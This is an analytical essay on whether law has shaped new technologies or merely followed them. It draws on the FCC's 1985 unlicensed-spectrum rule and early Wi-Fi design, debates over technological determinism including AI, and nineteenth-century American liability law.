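# Has law shaped the course of new technologies or only followed them?

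## What it would mean for law to shape a technology

Technology law is the study of how law and technology affect each other's development. Much of the field deals with how inventions affect law, such as whether computer code counts as a literary work for copyright, or whether an embryo in a laboratory is a person, property or something else. But a legal rule may also change what engineers build, how soon they build it, or who pays when a machine hurts someone. Legislators who propose liability rules for artificial intelligence are counting on such effects. How far has law changed the course of new technologies, and how often has it only caught up?

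Many lawyers assume that law only catches up with technology. They speak of the "pacing problem", the idea that law cannot move as fast as invention. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) traces the image of a race that law always loses through writing on railroads, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. Technological determinism is a related but stronger view, that technologies develop in an order set by physics and economic incentives, and that society and law adapt to them.

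People who say that law has fallen behind seldom define keeping up, Bennett Moses (2003) complained in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. Most new products need no new law. The latest car, for example, is subject to the ordinary rules of the road from its first day. A Massachusetts court readily accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram, Bennett Moses (2007) noted in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*. Ard and Crootof (2025), in their open coursebook *Technology Law*, call the idea that law cannot keep up a "false trope".

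These replies show that old law usually applies to new things, but applying to something is different from changing it. Speed limits apply to every new car, yet manufacturers still build cars that can far exceed them. A rule can also force a redesign even if it arrives decades after the technology.

American railroads are an example of a rule that came after the technology. Trains had run in the United States for some sixty years when Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers and power brakes. Inventors had patented working versions of both about twenty years earlier. By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, made its rule before Wi-Fi existed. In 1985 it opened three bands of radio spectrum to devices without individual licences, on condition that they used spread spectrum, a technique that transmits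 a signal over a much wider range of frequencies than the data need. Engineers at NCR, a maker of cash registers and computers, later designed one of Wi-Fi's forerunners to fit the rule.

### Five questions in place of one

A technology's trajectory here covers whether it appears, when, where, in what form, and who bears the harm it does. Asking only whether law shaped it is therefore too coarse for either case. The 1893 act came far too late to affect whether or when Americans got railroads, but it did affect the form of the equipment and who bore the harm, since brakemen had until then stood between the cars to couple them by hand.

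Crootof gives a similar list in the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026): law can shape what people invent, how they design it, what spreads, and when and how people use it. Where a technology is located and who bears its harms should be listed separately, because law can change either one without changing the machine.

Law can change where a technology is located without preventing it. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, reports that Google and Yahoo put their search servers outside Japan because they worried that Japanese copyright law would make search engines illegal. Chander argues more broadly that American legal reforms of the 1990s, which cut companies' liability risks online, help to explain why the leading internet companies grew up in the United States and not in Europe or Asia. A determinist could accept all of that and still maintain that search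 engines and social networks were bound to appear somewhere.

Law can also change who bears the harm from a technology, whether or not it changes the technology itself. The legal historian Morton Horwitz, on whose work Chander draws, argued that nineteenth-century American judges altered liability rules to favour industry, at the expense of the people least able to afford it. Other historians dispute this, as Chander acknowledges. If Horwitz is right, the law of that period had a large effect on who paid for industrial accidents, whatever its effect on the design of the machinery.

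Timing is harder to establish, and whether a technology appears at all is harder still, since a product that nobody built leaves few records. The best evidence tends to come from people who were deciding whether to invest. In *An Engineer's Summary of an ISM Band Wireless LAN*, an NCR engineer's account of the company's product, Tuch (1991) describes a "Catch 22" before 1985, when private research ran a high risk of earning no return because there was no spectrum in which to operate a wireless network. He credits the FCC's decision with opening the way to practical development.

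### The legal tools

Suppose a space heater tips over and sets fire to a flat. Under a rule of negligence, the maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the tenant has to show, for example, that a careful maker would have tested the heater on carpet. Under strict liability, the maker pays whether or not it was careless. Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products, draws on both rules. In much of the United States, a tenant who claims that the heater's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. All of these rules apply after the fire, and they influence the design only because the maker expects or fears that it will have to pay.

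Legislatures can also reduce what a maker stands to lose. A liability cap limits how much a defendant can be made to pay, so the maker knows the worst case in advance even if the tenant wins. A safe harbor protects makers from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as fitting a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips. Immunity protects against a whole class of lawsuits with few or no conditions. A safe harbor therefore gives makers a reason to fit the switch, which immunity does not, although immunity may make them more willing to enter the business.

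Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, determines which of these rules is in force. A federal heater statute might replace fifty state rules with a stricter one, a looser one or nothing. Ryan Calo said in March 2026 that Congress had already considered preempting state AI laws and had declined (UW News, *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book*, 2026).

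Finally, a legislature or agency can order the switch directly instead of leaving it to lawsuits. The FCC's 1985 rule combined such an order with a permission, letting anyone use the bands provided the radio used spread spectrum. The permission and the condition had quite different effects.

### A test for influence

Calo's book rejects the ideas that technology is inevitable and that it cannot be governed, according to Wu (2026), in *Book review*. That may be right in general, but it does not settle whether law shaped a particular technology. To say that it did is to claim that the technology would have developed differently under a different rule. Such a claim is convincing when it meets three conditions.

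1. The rule, or the expectation of it, came before the design choice.
2. Another workable design existed.
3. A comparison or a documentary record shows the difference that the rule made.

The first condition includes the expectation of a rule because companies design for rules they see coming. Timing also affects how much a rule can achieve. *Technology Law* points out that path dependence and lock-in make a technology's course harder to change over time. The second condition excludes rules that require only what physics already makes necessary. If only one kind of radio could work in a band full of interference, a law requiring that kind would not affect which kind was built.

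NCR's WaveLAN, a radio network for office computers, suits the test because its engineer, Tuch, wrote down his reasons. The FCC rule preceded it by several years, so the first condition holds. On the second, Tuch concedes that spread spectrum is not the optimal robust technique for a given bandwidth. The first reason he gives for using it is that the law required it. Radios in these bands needed a processing gain (a measure of how widely the signal is spread) of at least 10 decibels, or a factor of ten. WaveLAN transmitted eleven code pulses for every symbol of data, a gain of about 10.4 decibels. More spreading meant higher cost and wasted spectrum, so a design just above the legal minimum is what one would expect if the rule shaped it.

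The rule also influenced which variety of spread spectrum NCR chose. Frequency hopping jumps between narrow channels, and the FCC limited the width of those channels, which slowed data transmission. The agency had recently raised the limit from 25 to 500 kilohertz, but Tuch estimated that even this allowed only about 250 kilobits per second. NCR instead used direct sequence, which fills one wide channel, and reached 2 megabits per second.

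Tuch also gives a technical reason for spreading. A radio with neither spreading nor extra circuitry to correct for echoes could manage only around 300 kilobits per second indoors. The engineering therefore partly favored what the law required, and some spreading might have been used even without the rule. How cheaply a rival design could have matched WaveLAN in 1991 is uncertain.

Jackson (2009), in *The genesis of unlicensed wireless policy*, judges that the spread-spectrum requirement was technically unnecessary. The FCC later proposed dropping the processing-gain minimum, along with other "unnecessary regulations", and in 2002 it ended the restriction to two permitted techniques. It reasoned that newer digital methods had spectrum characteristics similar to those of direct sequence, as InternetNews reported in *FCC Amends Part 15 Wireless Rules*. The 2003 Wi-Fi standard used one of these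 methods to reach 54 megabits per second in a band where the previous standard had reached 11. Law therefore shaped the form of wireless networks for more than a decade, and engineers moved away from that form once they could.

The claim that Wi-Fi would not have existed without the 1985 permission is a bigger one, and the evidence for it is of a different sort. In *The Policy Origins of Wi-Fi*, Blevins (2023) argues that the technology owes both its existence and its wide adoption to federal policy. Negus and Petrick (2009), two industry veterans, draw on personal experience in *History of wireless local area networks (WLANs) in the unlicensed bands* and call those bands the key enabler of their industry.

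Comparisons between bands give some support. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023), which summarises Blevins's article, contrasts the 2.4 gigahertz band, which thrived under simple rules, with the 5 gigahertz band, which struggled while the FCC kept it in three separate pieces with different rules for each. But the bands also differ physically. Higher frequencies carry less well through walls, and Tuch's team started with the lowest of the three available bands to save money. A cleaner comparison is a band near 1.9 gigahertz that the FCC set aside for unlicensed data devices in the 1990s. It failed even though, as Jackson notes, its physical characteristics were essentially identical to those of the 2.4 gigahertz band. Existing users had to be moved out first, and complicated sharing rules raised the cost of equipment. The band was also much narrower.

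### Difference-in-differences

When they have enough data, economists make such comparisons with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose State A makes heater manufacturers strictly liable for fires and State B does not change its law. The invented figures below show the share of new heaters sold with a tip-over switch.

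| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (new rule) | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| State B (no new rule) | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 15 points |

The estimated effect of the rule is (50 − 20) − (40 − 25) = 15 points. Looking only at State A would give 30 points, but 15 of those come from a general trend, since switches were also spreading in State B, perhaps because they had become cheaper. Comparing the two states only after the rule would give 10 points, which is too low because State A started 5 points behind.

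This comparison works only if State A would have followed the same trend as State B without the rule. No one can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years. Technologies add another difficulty, because a manufacturer that sells nationally may respond to State A's rule by fitting the switch to every heater it makes. State B's figure then rises too, and the method understates the law's effect. A national rule leaves no unaffected state to compare, which is one reason the engineers' own papers matter so much in a case like Wi-Fi.

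### When the industry wants the rule

Suppose the heater makers in State A had already decided to fit switches, and lobbied for the new rule because it would hurt a cheaper rival that had not. The table would still show 15 points, but the rule would have caused little or none of it. The main difficulty in this subject is that industries lobby for the rules that later seem to have shaped them, so a technology can shape the law as well as be shaped by it.

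Chander's thesis is exposed to this problem. He argues that American authorities deliberately favoured internet companies, in what he calls "a kind of cobbled industrial policy". Yet lawmakers have every reason to favour an industry that already looks like a winner, and a comparison with Europe and Asia cannot by itself separate the help from the promise that attracted it. (Chander discloses that Google research awards supported his work.)

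The accounts of the 1985 rule conflict, but most of the evidence suggests that it did not result from lobbying. Urgent Communications' *Truly a watershed event* says several companies and industry groups petitioned the FCC and demonstrated that spread spectrum would work. Marcus Spectrum's *Origins of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth*, the account of Michael Marcus, the FCC staff member who pushed for the rule, calls it an internal initiative that every significant corporate interest except Hewlett-Packard opposed. Marcus has an obvious stake in that version, but Jackson also places the rule's origin inside the agency. The Regulatory Review describes overwhelming opposition from the telecommunications industry, with support from few besides Lucasfilm, which had been having trouble transmitting the voice of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. Public choice theory expects regulation to serve powerful private interests,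 so it would predict a rule that the industry supported.

Jackson thinks the spread-spectrum condition probably helped to win the rule's adoption, because it made an unfamiliar policy look "high tech" and unlikely to cause interference. If so, regulators may not have been willing to open the bands in 1985 without that condition, and the realistic alternative to a constrained WaveLAN was a later one or none.

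Once an industry existed, it lobbied. Jackson reports that Apple asked the FCC for more unlicensed spectrum in 1991 and 1995 and got it both times. The first request produced the failed band near 1.9 gigahertz, and the second produced the 5 gigahertz band, where the rules hampered Wi-Fi for years. An account of Wi-Fi that began in 1995 would show an industry shaping its own law, but it would leave out that the FCC had acted first, in 1985.

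## The case that technology sets its own course and law follows

The history of Wi-Fi fits technological determinism better than it may seem to. Engineers abandoned spread spectrum once the FCC stopped requiring it, so a determinist can say that the rule only delayed a better design.

Technological determinists can make a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that law never affects any part of a technology's development. The weak claim is that law can change when a technology arrives and what form it takes, but that societies able to build a useful technology eventually end up with it, whatever their laws. People who say that nobody can stop progress tend to switch between the two claims, but the arguments for the weak one are much better.

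### A fixed order of inventions

The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the classic argument in *Do Machines Make History?* He took his question from Karl Marx, who had linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists, on the assumption that a society's machines determine its social order, presumably including its laws. Heilbroner partly accepted that assumption, but he first asked whether machines arrive in a fixed sequence. If they do, law has little room to alter what comes next. He believed they do, and that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill as the next stage along "one and only one grand avenue of advance".

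He offered three pieces of evidence. Independent inventors often reach the same invention at about the same time, which suggests they are working at the same frontier of knowledge. Technology seldom skips stages. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example, or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or fifty years, which would be strange if inventions appeared at random.

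He saw two constraints behind this evidence. Inventors cannot go far beyond what people in their time know, and they cannot build what industry lacks the skill to make. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large, fairly accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Other industries also had to be able to supply the parts, which took a slow accumulation of capital. A medieval king therefore could not have brought the steam-mill into existence by passing a law.

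Heilbroner called this a plausible case, not a proof, and that seems right. Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that legal systems are, because the rival inventors usually worked under similar laws. Showing that law was irrelevant would require examples of inventors who reached the same result at the same time under very different rules. The absence of leaps shows that some inventions have to wait for others, but not that each stage has only one possible successor.

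One of his own footnotes gives a reason to doubt this. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan argued that inventions serving the same purpose arrive in clusters, so something must be causing them. But if there are 21 ways to fly, a legislature may have some say in how people fly even if it cannot decide whether they do.

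Heilbroner conceded that society has considerable influence on technology. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, he wrote, mainly because of government support, high labour costs and the absence of guild traditions. A more damaging concession was that he thought determinism was peculiar to a period in which markets had unleashed technical change while the institutions for controlling it were still rudimentary. He also traced the drive to invent to a market system built on private property, which is a legal institution. His account therefore implies that technology looks autonomous partly because property law encourages invention and partly because the laws for controlling technical change are undeveloped.

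Smith (1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays, and credited it with renewing the debate. *No True Scotland*, an essay from a series on technological contingency, recounts how Heilbroner later revised his position. He came to write of an "economic force field" under capitalism, which makes the path of technology easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome.

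### Competition between societies

A fixed order of inventions does not explain why a society would adopt them against its own laws or customs. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in which technologies they accept, and some technologies make them richer or stronger in war. Rivals must then adopt the same technologies or lose ground, and some are conquered. As this competition repeats, the useful technologies spread everywhere, whether or not anyone wanted that.

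Competition between countries is a more serious challenge to law's influence than simultaneous invention, because it applies even when laws work. A ban on a valuable technology might work perfectly inside the country that passed it. The technology would still spread there eventually if the country fell behind its neighbours and had to repeal the ban, or if a neighbour took the country over.

The same mechanism leaves room for law, because competition eliminates only those choices that put a society at a real disadvantage. No country was going to lose a war, or even much trade, because of the kind of radio signal its office computers used. Competition also works slowly, especially on societies that face few rivals. Dafoe concluded that determinist accounts and accounts that stress human choice can both be correct at different scales. Determinism fits whole societies over long periods, while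 choice matters more in the history of a single design.

### The argument applied to AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that artificial intelligence will set its own course. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They think AI agents that can do a whole job will be so useful that somebody will build them, even if many people hope developers will build only tools that assist workers. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

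Their evidence extends Heilbroner's. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations also developed similar technologies and institutions separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

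The telephone is an odd example to use in arguing that law does not matter. Lawyers for Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office on the same day. Bell's application was the fifth entry and Gray's document the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The episode is good evidence that the telephone would have been invented without Bell, but no evidence that it would have been invented without patents, since both men were pursuing one.

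Drago's *Technocalvinism* offers the Aztecs as a counterexample to determinism, since they put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. A determinist might dismiss the example as trivial, or say that the Aztecs were not the relevant kind of technological civilisation. *No True Scotland* warns against the second reply, because if a civilisation is defined as a society that developed certain technologies, then of course all civilisations converged on them.

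Still, the wheel reached Mexico with the Spanish conquest, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts. The Aztec case therefore counts against the idea that every society will invent what it can, but supports the idea that competition eventually spreads inventions.

Drago's reply on GPT-4 concerns the prerequisites. He argues that publishing the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, did not maximise Google's profits. He adds that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the reasoning is sound. If invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, then whatever determined when they appeared also largely determined when the invention did.

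### Bans that failed and bans that held

The Mechanize essay discusses law mainly through examples of its failure. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The essay could also have included peer-to-peer file sharing, which outlived the court rulings against its early operators.

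These failures show only that the laws missed their aims. A smuggled machine arrives later than one bought openly, and it may reach different buyers. Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how much delay any of the bans caused. They also grant that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, so they are making the weak claim, though the stream metaphor sounds like the strong one.

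They deal with the awkward cases by adding the condition that a technology has no close substitute. American regulation held back nuclear power, they say, because coal, gas and other sources could do the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Human cloning looks to them like a counterexample, but they discount it because any competitive advantage would take many decades to appear, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

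Drago objects that this narrows the thesis from a claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right to a claim about only those that offer an overwhelming advantage. He also calls it unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that whatever a society declined to build must not have been decisive. The first objection is fair, but the second holds only if people judge which technologies were decisive after the fact. Someone could instead say in advance which technologies have no close substitute and then see whether any country manages to do without them.

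His leading example supports his argument less than he thinks. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before either was cheap enough to compete with coal, as both now are. This shows public policy influencing the choice between sources of electricity. But electricity has many substitute sources, and the Mechanize founders allow that people can choose in such fields. The subsidies probably affected how soon renewable power became cheap, and a defender of the weak claim can accept that.

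(Both sides have something to sell. The Mechanize essay ends by recruiting software engineers, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is working on the kind of personal AI that his essay recommends.)

Other critics questioned the premise of competition. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, Kulveit conceded that humanity is poorly coordinated at present but argued that a civilisation able to act with intention could steer among possible technologies. Dafoe's mechanism depends on rivalry, so a treaty that all the rivals kept would stop it, at least for one technology. Commenters on Kulveit's post pointed to nuclear weapons, whose numbers have fallen since their Cold War peak and which no state has used in war since 1945. The weapons exist, as a determinist would expect, but states have still been able to choose how many to keep and what to do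 with them.

Several replies accept that the outcome is fixed but argue about how it will be reached. The LessWrong user senyakk, in *Human Agency at Stake*, agrees that automation is inevitable but thinks that people can still decide where it happens, how fast and for whose benefit. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, compares technological change to the end of British rule. Independence was probably coming to America, Canada, Australia and India in any case. Canada and Australia gained it through a slow transfer of power, whereas in India the break displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

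Matthew Barnett's reply to Kulveit supports this point, perhaps unintentionally. He wants to speed AI up because he expects it to produce medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. If timing matters that much, a law that changes only the timing can do significant good or harm.

### Does law always trail?

The claim that law always lags behind technology is a separate part of the determinist view, with its own theory. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is embedded in the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as closely related to the other two ideas in its title.

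Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason why law often arrives late, but it holds only if the strong claim that technology sets its own course is false. The dilemma arises only if the technology could have developed differently when it was young. If its course had been fixed from the start, society would have missed no opportunity by waiting. A late law can also still be effective, as the 1893 law on railroad couplers showed.

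Larry Downes, a writer on technology, instead blamed speed alone. An essay in The Bridge (2018) quotes his "law of disruption," which holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The essay attributes the widening gap largely to Moore's Law, the long-running increase in the power of computer chips, and to the way digital inventions build on one another. But the two rates have no common unit. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, but it is unclear what lawyers would count to measure legal change, and doubling the number of statutes every two years would not help the law keep up in any useful sense.

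Bennett Moses makes a similar complaint about the image of a race, which treats law and technology as if their progress could be measured. She identifies four kinds of real difficulty. A new technology may need special rules, make it unclear how an old rule applies, be wrongly covered or excluded by an old rule, or remove the reason for one. Otherwise the old rules are enough, and Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

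When trains began killing livestock in Illinois, the state's courts had to decide whether a railway line was private property or a kind of public road. In one case the supreme court called it a public road, and the railroad used that finding to argue that it had no duty to fence the line. A later decision took the opposite view, and the railroad won again. Judges had old law to apply from the beginning, and they used it to decide who would pay for the dead animals.

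Some of the lag is genuine, though, because new technology can raise questions that better drafting could not have settled in advance. A careful legislator can decide beforehand whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers bicycles, but no legislator writing before in vitro fertilisation could have been expected to say whether "mother" meant the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who bore the child, because until then they were always the same woman.

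Crootof and Ard (2021) argue in *Structuring Techlaw* that new technologies raise familiar sorts of legal uncertainty in new settings. It may be unclear whether a rule applies or which institution should decide, or a rule may apply but no longer achieve its purpose. More importantly, they argue that until the uncertainty is resolved, the people a technology harms must organise to change a default that permits it, while those who hope to profit must organise to change one that restricts it. The two groups usually differ in size and political power, so an early default may survive even when it was a mistake. The rules that kept unlicensed networks off the air before 1985 were a restrictive default.

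Some law therefore always applies during the waiting period. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and law shape each other, has made a similar objection to the idea of a "law lag," arguing that rules of property and liability exist before an invention does. An investor deciding whether to back a new machine already knows that the machine can be owned, that others may sue over injuries it causes, and roughly what a court will enforce in a contract. Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology*, saying that law is often far ahead of technology.

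This answers the claim that law always arrives second, but it does not establish that the earlier law made any difference. The critics' best point also makes any difference hard to detect. A general rule against careless injury applies to cars, churns and chatbots alike. Where every technology and every comparable country has the same rule, there is nothing to compare, so the rule's influence could be large but undetectable.

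Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a different conclusion from the same premise. He thinks that the general common law, made by judges case by case, already covers defamation by language models and injuries caused by AI systems, so legislatures should mostly leave new technologies alone. He warns that new statutes entrench the leading companies, discourage experiments and can lock in early designs. He may be right about the policy, but in warning that statutes can lock in early designs, he assumes that law can shape technology.

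### What would refute each claim

A single good counterexample refutes the strong claim that law never shapes technology. WaveLAN is one, because NCR designed the radio around the FCC's rule. The rule also came before the industry it governed, which refutes the claim that law always trails technology.

The weak claim is harder to test because "destination" doesn't specify a date. Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies to appear, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way. A fair test must set in advance how long a delay can last before it counts as a different outcome, and how alike two technologies must be to count as the same one. Evidence against the claim would then be a technology that was feasible, gave its users a large advantage and had no close substitute, but that a legal rule kept away for longer than the agreed period.

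Silk is the nearest historical candidate for a counterexample. One commenter on Kulveit's post notes that China kept silk-making from spreading westward from about 100 BCE until somewhere between 200 and 600 CE, despite enormous incentives to acquire it. The delay was 300 to 700 years, depending on how one counts. Export controls may not explain all of it, since silkworms are hard to raise and need mulberry leaves. Silk-making also existed in China throughout, so the controls affected only where people made silk. A determinist can call this a long postponement. But if a delay of several centuries does not count against the weak claim, a legislature could apparently accept that claim without giving up any reason to regulate.

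Human cloning may become a better test. Another commenter in the same thread suggests that copying exceptional mathematicians would give a country an immense advantage, which would make the present restraint more impressive than the Mechanize founders allow. The advantage would take at least twenty years to appear because the copies would have to grow up. If a state ignored the prohibitions and visibly prospered, quick imitation by its rivals would strongly support the weak claim, while decades without imitators would count strongly against it.

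Evidence on a smaller scale is easier to find. Two countries that trade with each other may adopt different rules for the same technology, and engineers in each will then build to the local rule. If technology sets its own course, the designs should converge once the rules change or competition has had time to work, as wireless networks did after the FCC relaxed its requirements in 2002. If the designs stayed different for decades after the legal difference ended, because factories, habits and related equipment had developed around each one, then law would have changed the long-term outcome too.

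## Making the builder pay for accidents

A general duty to pay for careless injuries covers every technology, but its terms have varied. American judges changed them during the nineteenth century, and in the late twentieth century American and British banks had opposite rules about card fraud. Researchers can use these differences to study whether the threat of damages changes what engineers build.

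### From damages to design

Suppose that one in every 1,000 space heaters tips over and starts a fire, and that each fire does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100 per heater. A tip-over switch would add $60 to the cost of a heater and cut the risk to one in 5,000, which lowers the expected harm to $20. The switch prevents $80 of harm for $60, so people as a whole are better off with it.

The maker, though, compares the $60 with the damages it expects to pay, and those depend on how many victims recover their losses.

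| Cost to the maker per heater | Without the switch | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | $0 | $60 |
| Damages if every victim recovers | $100 | $20 |
| **Total if every victim recovers** | **$100** | **$80** |
| Damages if half the victims recover | $50 | $10 |
| **Total if half the victims recover** | **$50** | **$70** |

If every victim recovers damages, the maker saves $20 a heater by fitting the switch. If only half do, the switch saves $40 in damages and costs $60, so a maker that cares only about profit leaves it off. The maker breaks even when three-quarters of victims recover, since 75% of $80 is $60. Victims fail to recover for many reasons. For example, the fire can destroy the evidence.

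The maker does the same sum for each further improvement. A better thermostat that cost $15 and halved the remaining risk would save only $10, so even a maker that paid for every fire would leave it out. In general, a firm adds safety until the next dollar of care saves less than a dollar of expected damages. Some heaters still burn at that point, and liability gives the maker no reason to go further. (Legal fees and bad publicity do give it a reason, because a lawsuit costs the maker more than the victim receives.)

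In this example, the maker would fit the switch under either negligence or strict liability. A court applying negligence would find the maker careless if it left out a $60 part that prevented $80 of harm. The maker would therefore pay $100 a heater in damages without the switch but only $60 with it, because a careful maker owes nothing for the fires that remain. Under strict liability it would pay $60 for the switch and $20 for the remaining fires, which is still less than $100. That last $20 falls on the tenants under negligence and on the maker under strict liability. Under strict liability, the maker will try to add it to the price, and some people will then decide not to buy a heater. Changing from one rule to the other could therefore shift a great deal of money without changing the design of any machine.

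That equivalence depends on courts judging care accurately, and they may not. If judges accept the custom of the trade as proof of reasonable care, no maker has a legal reason to fit a switch before its rivals do. Judges may also distrust new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new products with uncertain ones, even when the new products were safer on average.

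Buyers can make the switch worth fitting even without the threat of a lawsuit. If they understood the risk and expected to bear it themselves, they would pay up to $80 more for the safer heater. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, distinguish between buyer demand and protection from liability when they classify safety features. Child-resistant medicine containers protect a drug company in court, but many adults find them too hard to open. Syringes with retractable needles also protect their maker in court, but hospitals want them too, because a used needle can infect a nurse with HIV. Becton Dickinson, a maker of these syringes, built its strategy around the safety of healthcare workers. Liability makes the most difference to features that buyers will not pay for, either because they cannot see the risk or because the harm would fall on someone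 else, as when a fire spreads to a neighbour's flat.

### Did American judges subsidise the railroads?

In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), Horwitz argued that nineteenth-century judges favoured industry by replacing strict liability with negligence. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, dates the change to the years between 1820 and 1870. In its most famous case, Brown v. Kendall, Kendall had hit Brown in the eye with a stick while trying to separate two fighting dogs. In 1850 Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, held that Kendall was liable only if he had failed to take ordinary care.

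Workers fared worst. Shaw had already held in 1842 that a railroad did not have to pay an employee injured by a fellow employee's carelessness, reasoning that the worker could guard against it as well as the employer could. A worker who stayed in a job knowing its dangers was taken to have accepted them. Any carelessness by the victim, however slight, defeated the claim. In most states, courts held as a matter of law that an employer that followed the custom of its trade was not negligent. In 1888 Pennsylvania's supreme court said that an employer had to supply the tools that others in the business ordinarily used, but did not have to find the best ones known.

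Horwitz called all this a subsidy. State legislatures had openly supported canals in the 1820s and 1830s with monopolies, franchises and public debt. To give railroads cash, they would have had to raise taxes and debate it publicly, whereas judges could cut a railroad's costs through technical doctrine that few voters followed. Lawrence Friedman, another legal historian, agreed that the new rules favoured railroads but saw no conspiracy. Farmers and merchants wanted railroads as much as investors did, and he thought judges shared their enthusiasm.

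To test the argument, the law professor Gary Schwartz read every nineteenth-century opinion of the New Hampshire and California supreme courts on torts, the branch of law that covers accidental injury, for a 1981 article. For a 1989 article, he did the same for South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware from 1800 to 1860. Rabin (2002) summarizes the results in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*. Schwartz found little evidence that strict liability had ever been the general rule, so judges had little to abandon. Once industry arrived, the courts applied negligence vigorously against companies and were reluctant to dismiss a claim because the victim had also been careless. They held railroads and other carriers to a standard somewhere between negligence and strict liability. Schwartz admitted a large exception for injured workers and a smaller one for harm done by government.

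Gifford points out that Schwartz's sample omits New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, the centres of the economy and of legal thought, while California industrialised late. Rabin accepts most of Schwartz's reading but thinks he gave too little weight to the many situations in which defendants owed victims no duty of care or only a limited one. In those situations carelessness cost defendants little, however firmly courts spoke about negligence in other cases.

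A newer survey is also evidence against Schwartz's view, at least for the end of the century. Ranney (2022), in *Exploring the Fault Lines*, looked at supreme court decisions at ten-year intervals in New York, North Carolina, Wisconsin, Texas and California. He scored each appeal from +2, when the court overturned a defendant's win and ruled for the victim, to −2, when it did the reverse. By this measure, judges protected defendants in the late nineteenth century. Ranney calls the index crude, and a railroad with good lawyers could choose which verdicts to appeal, which would affect the scores whatever the judges' sympathies. Still, judges regularly overturned jury verdicts for injured people.

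Both sides of this debate assume that there was a meaningful system of accident liability before Brown v. Kendall. Open Casebook's *Notes* on the case, by John Fabian Witt and Karen Tani, give more credit to historians who doubt that, because very few Americans sued over bodily injuries before the middle of the nineteenth century. On this view, Brown v. Kendall began modern accident liability instead of cutting it back. Gifford's evidence helps explain why so few people sued. Courts barred injured people from testifying in their own cases until states started to repeal that rule in 1848, and for the first decades of the century they almost always treated contingent fees, under which a lawyer takes a share of the winnings, as unlawful. In the heater example, the share of victims who recover damages would have been close to zero. A strict rule that almost nobody could enforce may have put less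 pressure on designers than the supposedly lenient rule that replaced it.

Gifford thinks the machines changed the law. Locomotives maimed people far more severely than carts and horses had, and railroads had enough money to be worth suing. Judges faced the prospect of heavy liability for an industry the country wanted, so they relaxed the liability rule. He names four features of a new technology that influence liability law: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard the victims' claims are to prove, and how useful the public thinks it is.

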